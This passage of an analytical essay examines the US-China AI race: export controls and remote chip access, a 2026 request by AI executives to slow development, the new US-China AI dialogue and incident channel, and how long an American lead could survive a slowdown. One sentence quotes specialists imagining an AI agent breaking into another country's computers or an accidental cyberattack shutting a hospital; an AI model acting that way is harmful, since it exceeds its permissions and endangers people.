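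Renting has made up some of the shortage. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If the 2026 estimate is right and the new rule eventually stopped all remote access, Chinese companies would lose a quarter of the computing capacity they use. They would lose less if they could rent from data centres below the threshold, get licences or buy more chips at home.

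Some chips also get past the controls. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. A single social media post is weak evidence, but other reports of smuggling make the claim plausible.

Moonshot still came close to the American leaders with K3, so the controls haven't kept Chinese models far behind. The gap might be even smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips, and Beijing's own preference for Chinese chips accounts for part of the shortage.

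If export controls weaken foreign competitors, American developers should feel less pressure to hurry. Yet American companies spent far more in 2026 than in 2022. This increase is hard to explain if their main motive was fear of China. Competition with one another or customer demand would explain it better.

### When the companies asked to slow down

In September 2026 several leading AI executives supported a slower pace of development, but Trump refused for fear of losing ground to China. This episode supports the state-rivalry case better than any other, because the companies wanted a limit that only a government could impose on all of them, and rivalry with China kept the government from imposing it. The White House accord that followed did not limit their pace.

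Beijing was more open to international rules. Its foreign ministry spokesman called talks with Washington an "important pathway" and wanted the United Nations to take a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But press reports of China's statements mention risks, cooperation and human control without mentioning a limit on the pace of development. Chatham House argues that China can't accept inspections that would reveal its companies' training methods or confidential model weights to outsiders. Without some form of inspection, each country would have to trust the other's claim that it had slowed down.

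At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The Americans call this the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to carry warnings about events such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The technology analyst Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said China was behind but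 close enough to believe it could catch up.

In November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state news outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

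These promises concern how armies use AI and what governments tell each other, so a laboratory could respect all of them and still train a more powerful model. The chip dispute also continued. Washington had announced its new export rule three days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported.

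### Can governments prolong a race they didn't start?

Companies can start a race on their own and still need governments to end it. When Washington refuses to set a common limit, each American company has to keep worrying about the others. Export controls can also make the race worse. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan, giving both sides more to fear.

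Washington could probably allow some slowing without falling behind. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and a law halves their speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month:

8 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 16 months

If Chinese developers made some of their progress by copying American models, the lead would last longer, because slower American development would leave them less to copy. So even a government determined to stay ahead could accept a year of slower development, and Aschenbrenner thought a lead should be used this way. But after 16 months, the government would need either an agreement with China or a return to full speed.

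When companies have chosen to stop, governments have not forced them to keep going. There was no public sign that Washington ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to continue when they paused or delayed training in autumn 2026. Officials might react differently to a halt of a year or more, especially if Chinese models were about to overtake American ones. Companies are already unlikely to halt for that long because they fear their competitors, and as long as governments refuse a common limit, no company can count on the others to stop too.
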